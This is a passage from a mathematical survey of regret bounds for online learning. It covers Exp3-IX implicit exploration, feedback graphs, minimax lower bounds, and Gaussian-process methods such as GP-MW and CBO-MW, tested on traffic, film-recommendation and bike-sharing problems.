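Researchers widely believed that a high-probability bound required this forced exploration. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that it does not. Exp3-IX runs multiplicative weights on the estimate

sₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γ) if aₜ = a, and 0 otherwise,

and never mixes in uniform play. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, had introduced this estimate for a related problem.

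On average, sₜ(a) equals the true value multiplied by pₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γ), so it is too low. With γ = 0.0034, the value for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is under 1% for an action with probability ½ and 97% for one with probability 0.0001. Rarely chosen actions therefore look better than they are, and the learner returns to them sooner, which is why the technique is called implicit exploration. No single draw can add more than 1/γ to an estimated total. In the two-action example, the unlucky draw of A would add about 235 instead of 10,000.

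Neu's proof first shows that the estimates rarely overshoot. Fix an action a, and let x = 2γℓ̂ₜ(a), where ℓ̂ₜ(a) is the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. If the learner plays a, then because losses are at most 1,

2γsₜ(a) ≤ 2γℓₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γℓₜ(a)) = x/(1 + x/2) ≤ ln(1 + x).

(The last two expressions are equal at x = 0, and the derivative of the first, 1/(1 + x/2)², is never more than the derivative of the second, 1/(1 + x).) If the learner plays something else, everything is 0. In both cases exp(2γsₜ(a)) is at most 1 + 2γℓ̂ₜ(a). The exponential has become linear in an unbiased estimate, so its average is easy to bound even when pₜ(a) is tiny:

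E[exp(2γsₜ(a))] ≤ 1 + 2γℓₜ(a) ≤ exp(2γℓₜ(a)), given the past.

It follows that the quantity

Zₜ = exp(2γ × (a's estimated total − a's true total, up to round t))

starts at 1 and never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Markov's inequality, the estimated total exceeds the true total by x or more with probability at most exp(−2γx). Setting this to δ/K and taking the union over all K actions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action a satisfies

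Σₜ sₜ(a) − Σₜ ℓₜ(a) ≤ ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

Under full information, no union bound over the K actions was needed, because the random gap between the learner's realized and expected payoffs was the same in all K comparisons. When the learner sees only its own payoff, each action has its own estimation error and the best action is not known in advance, so the error bounds must hold for all K actions at once.

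The proof also needs a bound on S, the sum of the estimates over all rounds and actions. Proving this bound does not require a union bound. Only one action has a non-zero estimate in any round, so exp(2γ Σₐ sₜ(a)) ≤ 1 + 2γ Σₐ ℓ̂ₜ(a), and the same argument gives 2γS ≤ 2γKT + ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now set η = 2γ and apply the multiplicative-weights inequality to the estimates:

Σₜ pₜ·sₜ − Σₜ sₜ(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σ_b pₜ(b)sₜ(b)².

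Since pₜ(b)sₜ(b) is at most 1, the double sum is at most S. The definition of sₜ also gives pₜ·sₜ = ℓₜ(aₜ) − γ Σ_b sₜ(b), so the learner's actual loss is at most Σₜ sₜ(a) + (ln K)/η + ηS. Allowing each of the two concentration bounds a failure probability of δ/2 yields

realised regret ≤ (ln K + ln(2K/δ))/η + ηKT + ln(2/δ).

The learner's actual losses appear from the start, so there is no Azuma–Hoeffding step for its draws. Neu's theorem sets η = √(2 ln K / (KT)) and states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

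realised regret ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

The last line of the proof gives a slightly better result, with √(KT/(2 ln K)) in place of √(2KT/ln K). The table compares the guarantees for K = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Learner | Feedback | What the bound covers | As stated | From the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | Full information | Realised regret | 230 | 230 |
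| Exp3 | Bandit | Pseudo-regret | 679 | 679 |
| Exp3-IX | Bandit | Realised regret | 2,448 | 1,905 |
| Exp3.P | Bandit | Realised regret | 3,749 | 2,924 |

Even the better bound for Exp3-IX, 0.19 per round, is about eight times the Hedge bound of 0.023. To guarantee average regret of at most 0.05 with the same confidence, Hedge needs about 2,100 rounds and Exp3-IX about 145,000.

### Bounds for one δ and bounds for every δ

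The value of η in Neu's theorem does not involve δ, so a single learner satisfies the bound for every δ. The price is that the bound grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). A learner who cares about one particular δ can instead choose

η = √((2 ln K + ln(2/δ))/(KT)),

which gives 2√(KT(2 ln K + ln(2/δ))) + ln(2/δ) and grows only like √(ln(1/δ)). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the two choices compare as follows.

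| δ | Same η for every δ | η tuned to this δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,905 | 1,825 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,510 | 2,780 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5,559 | 3,658 |

Tuning matters mainly when a union bound makes δ very small. If 1,000 learners must all stay within their bounds with probability 95%, each gets δ = 0.00005, and tuning lowers each learner's bound from 2,929 to 2,477.

A bound that holds for every δ controls expected regret better than one tuned to a single δ. A pseudo-regret bound is not enough against an adaptive adversary, so Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound the expected realised regret of Exp3.P by integrating its high-probability bound over all δ. In the example, the same calculation for Exp3-IX gives an expected regret of at most 1,608. A single bound tuned to δ = 1/T gives 2,420 and contains an extra ln T.

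Exp3-IX can also run when T is unknown. With η = √(ln K / (Kt)) in round t and γ half of that, the leading term of its regret bound rises from 2√(2KT ln K) to 4√(KT ln K). The analysis requires the learner to fix this schedule in advance, which rules out learning rates that depend on the observed losses, like those of AdaHedge.

### Neu's experiment

Neu tested Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on ten actions with random losses of 0 or 1 over a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5 and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. The ninth action has the lowest total loss until around round 833,000, when the tenth's total becomes lower. A learner that has given up on the tenth action by the halfway point must rediscover it.

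Each algorithm ran 50 times at each learning rate, with rates ranging from a hundredth to a hundred times the value that theory recommends. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and handled the change in losses far more reliably than Exp3. These results support the case against forced exploration, although 50 runs of one problem are too few to measure rare failures. In several experiments, learners using implicit exploration played every action roughly √T times without being forced to. Neu left open whether that much exploration is necessary.

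### Seeing some of the other losses

Since K appears under the square root, bandit bounds become useless when there are many strategies. With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the leading term of the Exp3-IX bound is about 23,500, which is more than the learner could lose. But if each strategy recommends one of ten actions, playing an action reveals the loss of every strategy that recommended it. Neu's Exp4-IX keeps a weight on each strategy and updates all the weights from the loss estimates for the ten actions. Its bound replaces ln K with the logarithm of the number of strategies and keeps K = 10 elsewhere. With 1,000 strategies and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,668, compared with 1,905 for the ten actions alone.

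Feedback graphs generalise this idea. An arrow from action i to action j means that playing i reveals the loss of j. The learner has bandit feedback if every action points only to itself, and full information if the graph has every possible arrow. The learner divides each loss it sees by γ plus the probability of seeing it. When every action reveals its own loss, the best regret is of order √(αT), up to logarithms, where the graph's independence number α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them. α equals K for bandit feedback and 1 for full information.

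Neu's high-probability bound for this setting also contains a term of order K, ignoring logarithms. A learner who sees several losses in one round has several non-zero estimates, so the argument that bounded S without a union bound no longer works. Neu instead bounds each action's estimate separately and adds up K error terms. If a million strategies choose among ten actions, α is at most 10, and √(αT) is 1,000 for T = 100,000, but the extra term of a million exceeds T and makes the bound useless. Luo and colleagues removed this term by applying a stronger form of Freedman's inequality to the whole sum. Their bound for Exp3-IX is of order √(α₁ + … + α_T) + maxₜ αₜ, up to logarithms, and holds even if an adversary changes the graph in every round.

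Some actions do not reveal their own loss. A spam filter that discards a message never finds out whether the user wanted it. If it delivers the message, it learns the loss of both choices. Optimistically low loss estimates are dangerous here, because a learner who usually discards messages gets little evidence that discarding has become a mistake. When an action that does not reveal its own loss has a probability above ½, Luo and colleagues add to its estimated loss instead of subtracting from it, and they recover the same rate.

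If the learner can see some losses only by playing particular actions that may have high losses, regret of order T^(2/3) is the best possible. Playing these revealing actions in a fraction ε of rounds adds about εT to the regret, and errors in the loss estimates add about √(T/ε). The two terms are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3). Luo and colleagues gave the first high-probability bound at this rate.

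### Whether the ln K is necessary

The ln(K/δ) in these bounds comes from a union bound over the K actions. The ln K can be removed against an oblivious adversary, where the best high-probability rate is √(KT ln(1/δ)), but not against an adaptive one. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, prove that for small enough δ and large enough T, every learner has some adaptive adversary that forces a regret of at least c√(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least δ, where c is a universal constant.

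Their adversary secretly picks about K/32 favourable actions and lowers the loss of each by up to ε. All actions share a random baseline loss, which obscures the reduction but cancels in the regret. Once the learner has played a favourable action 4T/K times, the adversary stops lowering that action's loss. The learner therefore benefits from the reduction in at most K/32 × 4T/K = T/8 rounds, while a favourable action that it plays fewer than 4T/K times keeps its reduction in all T rounds. The regret against such an action is of order εT.

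To prevent this, the learner would have to exhaust every favourable action. It has time to exhaust only a quarter of the K actions, so it would need to identify the favourable ones. If ε² × 4T/K is a small multiple of ln K, the evidence is too weak to identify them, and at least one favourable action usually remains unexhausted. Solving for ε gives a value of order √(K ln K / T), so εT is of order √(KT ln K).

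The benchmark is somewhat artificial, as with tit-for-tat. The surviving action kept its discount only because the learner rarely played it, so no learner could have earned the benchmark's total by always playing that action.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove their results for a larger problem, in which the learner chooses m of d items in each round and sees only the total loss of its selection. Choosing 10 items out of 50 gives about 10 billion possible sets, too many to store a weight for each. Their algorithm keeps one weight per item and picks a set with probability proportional to the product of its items' weights. It then does the following:

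1. It estimates the loss of every item from the one total it sees, using the probabilities with which pairs of items appear together. For m = 1, this is ordinary importance weighting.
2. It subtracts a bonus that is larger for sets containing rarely chosen items, as in Exp3.P. The bonus is a sum over items, so the updated probabilities are still products of item weights.
3. It adjusts the weights to keep every item's chance of selection away from 0 and 1, which limits the size of the next estimates.

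If the loss of every set lies between −1 and 1, the regret is at most 160√(dT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is now the number of sets. For sets of 10 items out of d = 50, K is about 10 billion, but the union bound over the sets adds only 23 to the logarithm, and the factor multiplying T and the logarithm is only 50. An earlier algorithm by Zimmert and Lattimore achieved the same rate, but a direct implementation needs a weight for every set. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when δ is small and the game is long. The constant 160 is large, so in the same example with δ = 0.05, the bound drops below the trivial limit of 2T only after about 8.3 million rounds.

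## Replacing unseen payoffs with confidence bounds

Exp3 treats every round as a new set of losses, so it learns about an action only by playing it. In many games this wastes information. A driver who finds out how crowded each road was this morning can estimate how long the other routes would have taken, because travel time depends on traffic in the same way every day. *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in an algorithm called GP-MW. After each round, the player sees the other players' actions and a noisy measurement of its own payoff. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the unknown payoff function, computes an upper confidence bound on what each action would have earned, and runs multiplicative weights on these bounds as if they were the true payoffs.

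In round t, the other players take the joint action bₜ, and action a gives the player a payoff of u(a, bₜ). The function u is unknown, takes values between 0 and 1, and stays the same throughout the game. The other players may still react to the player in any way. In some games the player needs to see only a summary of bₜ, such as the number of cars on each road.

### Predicting payoffs with a Gaussian process

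A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Here the points are joint actions x = (a, b), and the mean is 0 everywhere. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, so it determines how much an observation at one point reveals about the value at another. The linear kernel xᵀx′ produces linear functions. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2l²)), produces very smooth functions that vary over distances of about l. Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that controls smoothness, and a small ν produces rough functions. All kernels below satisfy k(x, x) ≤ 1.

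Suppose the player has t noisy payoffs y from joint actions x₁, …, xₜ, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation ρ. Let C be the t × t matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and c(x) the vector with entries k(xᵢ, x). The model's prediction at x and the variance of that prediction are

μₜ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(C + ρ²I)⁻¹y,

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(C + ρ²I)⁻¹c(x).

For example, take a squared exponential kernel with l = 1 and noise of ρ = 0.5, and suppose the first observed payoff is 0.8. At the observed point, the predicted payoff becomes 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.45. At a distance of 1, it is 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.84, and at a distance of 3, the observation barely changes the prediction or its standard deviation.

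The true payoff function is not random, and the Gaussian process serves only as a tool for making predictions. The regret guarantee instead assumes that u is not too rough, as measured by a norm that comes from the kernel. A weighted sum of kernel functions, Σᵢ cᵢk(xᵢ, ·), has squared norm Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). These sums and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). If u has norm at most B, then

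|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ B√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

With the squared exponential kernel above, payoffs at points 0.1 apart differ by at most about 0.1B. The player must choose the kernel and know a value of B in advance.

### The confidence event

With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true payoff function stays inside an error band around the predictions, for every joint action x and in every round t:

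|u(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ₋₁(x), where βₜ = B + √(2(γₜ₋₁ + ln(2/δ))).

The number γₜ is the maximum information gain,

γₜ = max ½ ln det(I + ρ⁻²C),

where the maximum is over all choices of t joint actions. It measures how much t noisy observations can reduce the uncertainty about the function. If each observation also reveals a lot about other points, there is soon little left to learn, and γₜ grows slowly.

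Sessa and colleagues take this band from earlier work on bandits. To prove it, split the prediction error into two parts. One part arises because the model pulls its predictions towards 0, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by Bσₜ(x). The other part comes from the noise. If ε is the vector of noise terms, the same inequality bounds this part by σₜ(x)√S, where

S = ρ⁻²εᵀC(C + ρ²I)⁻¹ε.

It remains to bound S. For any function g fixed in advance, the quantity

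exp(Σₛ g(xₛ)εₛ/ρ² − Σₛ g(xₛ)²/(2ρ²))

starts at 1 and never rises on average as the rounds go by. Averaging it over functions g drawn from the Gaussian process preserves this property, and the average works out to

exp(S/2)/√det(I + ρ⁻²C).

By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever reaches 2/δ is at most δ/2. As long as it stays below 2/δ, S is less than ln det(I + ρ⁻²C) + 2 ln(2/δ), which is at most 2(γₜ + ln(2/δ)). This gives the second part of β. The proof needs no union bound over joint actions or rounds.

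The information gain depends heavily on the kernel. For a linear payoff function of d features, it is at most (d/2) ln(1 + T/(dρ²)). With three features, ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 19. If the payoffs are 900 unrelated numbers in a 30 × 30 table, the corresponding bound is about 3,160.

### The algorithm and its regret bound

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, had used error bands of this kind to maximise an unknown function with no opponents. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, always picks the point with the highest upper confidence bound. That rule is deterministic, so an opponent could exploit it. GP-MW uses the same kind of bound but draws its actions at random. With equal starting weights, each round goes as follows:

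1. Draw aₜ from the mixed strategy pₜ.
2. Observe bₜ and the noisy payoff yₜ.
3. For every action a, compute the optimistic payoff Uₜ(a), which is μₜ₋₁(a, bₜ) + βₜσₜ₋₁(a, bₜ) clipped to the interval [0,1].
4. Multiply the weight of every action a by exp(−η(1 − Uₜ(a))).
5. Add the new observation to the data and update the model.

The learning rate is the usual η = √(8 ln K / T).

On the confidence event, no true payoff exceeds its optimistic version. For any fixed action a, therefore,

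Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ) ≤ [Σₜ Uₜ(a) − Σₜ Uₜ(aₜ)] + Σₜ [Uₜ(aₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

The first bracket is the realised regret of multiplicative weights on the optimistic payoffs. The player sees all K of these in every round, so the full-information bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the bracket is at most

√(T ln K / 2) + √(T ln(2/δ) / 2)

for every a.

The last sum arises because u is unknown. On the confidence event, an optimistic payoff exceeds the true one by at most the full width of the band, 2βₜσₜ₋₁(aₜ, bₜ). Since βₜ never decreases, the sum is at most 2β_T Σₜ σₜ₋₁(aₜ, bₜ).

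To bound the summed widths, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the information gained from the points actually played equals ½ Σₜ ln(1 + ρ⁻²σ²ₜ₋₁(aₜ, bₜ)), so this sum is at most γ_T. The variances lie between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is concave, so

σ² ≤ ln(1 + ρ⁻²σ²)/ln(1 + ρ⁻²).

The variances therefore add up to at most 2γ_T/ln(1 + ρ⁻²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations add up to at most √(2Tγ_T/ln(1 + ρ⁻²)).

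The confidence event and the event that the Hedge bound holds each fail with probability at most δ/2. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

realised regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2) + √(T ln(2/δ) / 2) + 2β_T√(2Tγ_T / ln(1 + ρ⁻²)).

Sessa and colleagues state the result without constants. For fixed B and δ, it is of order √(T ln K) + γ_T√T.

Optimism keeps the best action's estimation error out of the bound. The last term contains only the widths at joint actions that occurred, and these shrink as data accumulate. If the player used the predictions μₜ₋₁ instead, the bound would also include the error for the best action. A player who underestimated that action might never collect the data to correct the mistake.

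### Why the payoffs need clipping, and why the current payoff must wait

In the first round, the prediction is 0 everywhere and the standard deviation is 1 if k(x, x) = 1. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the unclipped upper bound is 3.7 for every action, although no payoff can exceed 1. This wider range would loosen the regret bound for multiplicative weights. Clipping the upper bound at 1 prevents this and keeps the estimates optimistic.

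The upper bounds must also be clipped at 0, because noise can push them below 0 when the confidence event fails. Sessa and colleagues clip only at 1, since on the confidence event every upper bound is at least the true payoff and therefore nonnegative. But the proof must not assume that event while bounding the effect of the player's random draws. Clipping at both ends keeps the payoffs in [0,1] in every run, so the Hedge bound holds with its full probability. This also repairs the proof for the original algorithm, because with the same random draws both versions play identically whenever the confidence event holds.

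The optimistic payoffs for round t must come from a model that uses only data from earlier rounds. They may depend on bₜ, because the opponents choose it without seeing the player's draw, but they must not depend on yₜ. Suppose every true payoff is ½ and the player has no relevant data, so every optimistic payoff is 1. If the player updated the model with yₜ first, the estimate for the action just played would fall to about ½, while estimates for unrelated actions stayed at 1. The drawn action would then look worse than average in every such round, whichever action it was. These differences would not cancel over time, just as they would not if an opponent saw the draw before choosing the losses.

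### How the bound depends on the number of actions

GP-MW's bound depends on the number of actions K only through √(T ln K), as in the full-information bound, provided that γ_T does not grow with K. The table compares the guarantees on realised regret over 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.05. For GP-MW, the payoff is a linear function of three features with B = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The bounds for Hedge and Exp3-IX assume that the player observes payoffs without noise.

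| Actions | Hedge, full information | GP-MW | Exp3-IX, bandit feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 230 | 4,698 | 1,905 |
| 100 | 274 | 4,743 | 7,289 |
| 1,000 | 308 | 4,777 | more than 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 4,854 | more than 10,000 |

With few actions, GP-MW has a worse guarantee than Exp3-IX, because learning the payoff function adds more to its regret bound than it removes. The GP-MW bound becomes the smaller of the two at about 48 actions. With a million actions, it is still below the largest possible regret, which the Exp3-IX bound exceeds.

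GP-MW's constants are probably larger than necessary. Srinivas and colleagues found that GP-UCB performed better on simulated functions when they made its error band √5 times narrower than the theory recommends.

Seeing the opponents' actions does not by itself improve the worst-case guarantee. If the payoffs for different joint actions are unrelated, the player has to learn each one separately, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. GP-MW's advantage comes from similar joint actions having similar payoffs.

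Sessa and colleagues also cover continuous actions, provided that switching between two actions changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between them. The player runs GP-MW on a grid that becomes finer as T grows. If the player's action has m coordinates, each between 0 and 1, the grid has (L√(mT))ᵐ points. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 20,000 points for two coordinates but about 560 billion for five. The regret bound depends on the number of points only through its logarithm, so it remains useful even when the grid is too large to compute with.

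### Which kernels keep the regret sublinear

The guarantee is sublinear if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. The growth rate of γ_T depends on the kernel and on d, the number of coordinates in the joint action. The table omits constant factors and, for the Matérn kernels, logarithmic factors as well.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | When GP-MW's bound is sublinear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | d ln T | Always |
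| Squared exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) | Always |
| Matérn, 2009 bound | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) | If 2ν > d(d + 1) |
| Matérn, 2020 bound | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | If 2ν > d |

The first three rows come from Srinivas and colleagues, and GP-MW's original analysis used their results. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) proved the fourth in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, and it matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They treat the kernel as a sum of infinitely many features of decreasing importance, keep the most important ones, and bound the contribution of the rest. For ν = 2.5, the older bound on γ_T makes GP-MW's guarantee sublinear only when d = 1, while the newer one makes it sublinear for d up to 4 with no change to the algorithm.

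Since d counts the coordinates of every player's action, adding players can make the guarantee useless, even with the squared exponential kernel. With d = 4 and T = 10,000 rounds, (ln T)^(d+1) is about 66,000, while √T is 100. If payoffs depend on the opponents only through a summary, such as traffic on a few roads, d stays fixed as the number of players grows.

*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) partly remedies the problem for rough functions in high dimensions by replacing the noise variance ρ² in C + ρ²I with a larger constant, chosen to suit the kernel's smoothness. For GP-UCB with a Matérn kernel, this gives regret of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear for every ν and d. With ν = 2.5 and d = 5, the exponent is 0.83, compared with 1 in the earlier analysis. GP-MW's regret from learning the payoff function is the same kind of sum of widths,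 so the same adjustment should help there.

The factor of γ_T in front of √T is the product of two factors of √γ_T, one from the summed widths and the other from β_T. When there are no opponents, the SupKernelUCB algorithm avoids the second factor by collecting data in batches, so that the noise in a batch does not influence where the algorithm samples. This approach is harder to apply in a game because a player controls only its own part of each joint action.

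Researchers had hoped to remove the second factor by proving a narrower error band. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, show that this cannot work for every kernel. They add a linear kernel to one for periodic functions and construct a rule that chooses sample points based on past observations. Under this rule, the prediction error at a point fixed before any data arrive is at least a constant times (B + √γ_T)σ_T(x) with probability at least 6/11, when the model's constant matches the noise variance. Whether narrower bands exist for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels is still open. The result also does not show that GP-MW's actual regret must be this large, since a different proof might avoid using the band at every point.

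### Experiments with GP-MW

Sessa and colleagues first tested GP-MW on ten random 30 × 30 games, each lasting 200 rounds. They drew the payoffs from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and l = 6, which gives neighbouring entries a correlation of about 0.99. Both players received the same payoff, with noise as large as the typical variation between entries. Against an opponent who played at random, GP-MW had much lower regret than Exp3.P, but higher regret than Hedge with noiseless full information. GP-MW also had lower regret than Exp3.P when the two played each other. A player can see at most 200 of the 900 joint actions in 200 rounds, so GP-MW had to estimate the other payoffs from those of similar joint actions. The test favoured GP-MW because its model used the same kernel that had generated the payoffs.

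The second experiment used the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Each of 528 agents sent a fixed amount of traffic from one junction to another along one of up to five routes. The travel time on a segment rose with the fourth power of its traffic. Over 100 rounds, 100 randomly chosen agents learned while the rest always took their shortest route. An agent running GP-MW saw its own noisy travel time and the traffic on the segments it might use. The agent's kernel combined a linear part for its route with a polynomial part for total traffic.

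Agents using GP-MW had much lower average regret and less congestion than agents using Exp3.P or Q-BRI, an earlier algorithm that needs the same feedback as GP-MW. Hedge, which received the exact travel times of all routes, was the full-information benchmark. When Sessa and colleagues increased the number of learning agents, congestion fell with Hedge and GP-MW but not with Exp3.P or Q-BRI, which learned too slowly. However, GP-MW had a head start because the experimenters used 200 random outcomes to set its kernel's parameters before play began.

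In the third experiment, the learner recommended films without knowing in advance who the user would be. The experiment used the MovieLens dataset, with ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The learner chose a film, an adversary simultaneously chose a user, and the payoff was that user's predicted rating. The experiment compared GP-MW with two deterministic methods. GP-UCB chose the film with the highest upper confidence bound for any user, and StableOpt chose the film whose lowest upper confidence bound across users was highest.

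GP-MW's average regret fell over time, while that of the other two methods levelled off at a constant, both when the adversary picked users at random and when it used Hedge. Predictability does not explain the result with random users, because they cannot exploit a deterministic rule as an adaptive adversary can. The more likely reason is that the deterministic methods optimise for the most enthusiastic or the most critical user, while external regret depends on all the users who actually appear.

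### Sampling optimistic payoffs

Multiplicative weights can also run on optimistic payoffs drawn by random sampling. Thompson sampling, a bandit method, draws payoffs from the model's current normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It often performs well with a single learner, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* that it can fail in games because its samples are too often below the true payoff.

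In their example, the player earns 1 if both players choose the same one of two options and 0.9 otherwise, and the opponent always chooses the response that is worst for the player. The player uses regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. After the first round, the player settles on one option, say the second, and the opponent responds with the first. The player now earns 0.9 per round and could earn 1 by switching. But it has never seen the payoff for both choosing the first option, so its samples for that payoff average 0, while those for the second option settle near 0.9. With a probability that stays above a positive constant, the player never switches, and its regret grows linearly.

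To fix this, Li and colleagues draw several samples for each action, take the largest, and clip it to [0,1]. With ten samples from a standard normal distribution, the clipped maximum averages about 0.95. The untried option then looks better than 0.9, and the player returns to it.

The analysis splits regret into three parts: the learning rule's regret on the sampled payoffs, any amount by which the samples fall below the true payoffs, and the amount by which they exceed the true payoffs of the actions played. Taking enough samples keeps the second part small, and the information gain limits the third. Combined with Hedge, the method has expected regret of order √(T ln K) + √(Tγ_T ln(KT)), which removes a factor of √γ_T from GP-MW's bound. However, this guarantee is weaker because it averages over payoff functions drawn from the model's own Gaussian process, while GP-MW's bound holds with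 high probability for every function with norm at most B.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on a problem in which a radar tries to avoid the frequencies of an adaptive jammer. To reach an average regret of 0.01, optimistic sampling with Hedge needed 31% as many samples as GP-MW and 3.7% as many as Exp3. On the Sioux Falls network, their best combination, optimistic sampling with regret matching, needed 16% as many samples as GP-MW to reach the same average regret. Most of that saving came from changing the learning rule. Their figures imply that replacing Hedge with regret matching, while keeping GP-MW's upper confidence bounds, reduces the samples by about 78%, whereas replacing only the upper confidence bounds with optimistic sampling reduces them by about 25%. Regret matching has a weaker worst-case bound than Hedge, of order √(TK), but K was small here because each agent had at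 most five routes.

### When conditions change, and easier targets

*Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) extended GP-MW to games whose payoffs depend on conditions that the player sees before acting, such as the capacity of each road that day. Regret is now measured against the best fixed policy, which may choose a different action for each condition. If there are n possible conditions, the player can keep separate weights for each one but use all its data to fit a single payoff function. The regret is then of order √(nT ln K) + γ_T√T, compared with √(nTK ln K) for a standard bandit algorithm with separate weights. When there are too many conditions to treat separately, the player groups similar ones together, but the regret bound then grows faster with T.

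Two 2026 papers use the same feedback as GP-MW in two-player zero-sum games and obtain regret that grows only logarithmically or polylogarithmically with T, because they measure regret against a lower target. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), the target is the highest payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee against any opponent. The learner computes upper confidence bounds for the whole payoff matrix and plays the action with the best worst case under these bounds. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed action can lose every round, so the target is 0 and any play meets it.

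*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) measures regret against the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff that a mixed strategy can guarantee. Against the opponent who played rock in 60 of 100 rounds, a learner with a total loss of 50 meets this target exactly, but its external regret is 20 because always playing paper would have lost only 30. Polylogarithmic rates are impossible for external regret, because random losses can force it to grow like √T.

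## A team of learners with a shared reward

Sometimes one organisation controls several decisions and cares only about the total result. Suppose a bike-sharing operator has five trucks, each dropping its bikes at one of 116 depots overnight. The number of trips the next day depends on all five choices, the weather and demand. A single learner could treat every combination of depots as one action, but there are 116⁵, or about 21 billion. Even if the trucks are interchangeable, about 190 million remain. In general, m decisions with K options each give Kᵐ joint actions.

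The obstacle is computation, because a learner with 21 billion weights would have to update all of them every night. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of actions, so if the learner saw every reward, its expected-play regret over 200 days would be at most 49.

*Adversarial Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Sussex, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for a single learner, CBO-MW, and a distributed version, D-CBO-MW, with a separate learner for each decision. The distributed version builds on *Online Submodular Resource Allocation with Applications to Rebalancing Shared Mobility Systems* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021), which first used such a team of learners to place bikes.

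### Modelling the system as a causal graph

A causal graph shows which quantities in a system directly affect which others. Each quantity is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. In the bike system, the bikes at a region's depots affect how many trips start there, and the regional trip counts add up to the total. Weather and demand affect every region.

The value at each node is an unknown function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), the learner's action at that node and any outside influence, plus noise. The learner knows the graph but not the functions. After each round it sees the value at every node and the outside influences, which an adversary may have chosen. *Graph Agnostic Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) studies the case where the learner must also discover the graph, but does not focus on adversaries.

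CBO-MW fits a Gaussian process to each node and runs multiplicative weights on optimistic rewards. GP-MW is the special case with a single node. With several nodes, the optimistic reward of a joint action is the highest expected reward under any set of functions that lie within all the error bands. Setting every node to the top of its band may not give this maximum. If an intermediate value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and the reward peaks when it is 0.4, the optimistic reward uses 0.4 rather than 0.6.

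Sussex and colleagues therefore write each candidate function as μ + βση, where η takes values between −1 and 1 and may vary from point to point. They represent η with a neural network and search for the best one by gradient ascent from several random starts. Their guarantee assumes that this search finds the exact maximum, as they state in the 2024 conference version. If the search stops at a lower value, the estimate may fall below the true reward and no longer be optimistic.

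The graph helps because several small models can be easier to learn than one large model. A single model of total trips has 119 inputs, one for each depot and three for the day's temperature, rainfall and demand. If the operator divides the city into 15 regions, a regional model has about 11 inputs on average. With the squared exponential kernel, the bound on information gain grows like (ln T)^(d+1) for d inputs, so it grows much more slowly for a regional model than for the single model.

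On the other hand, errors can grow as they pass through the graph. Let N be the number of arrows on the longest path to the reward and Δ the largest number of parents of any node. If L_f and L_σ limit how steeply the true functions and the models' standard deviations can change, the error bound for a round contains the factor

2βₜ(1 + L_f + 2βₜL_σ)ᴺ Δᴺ.

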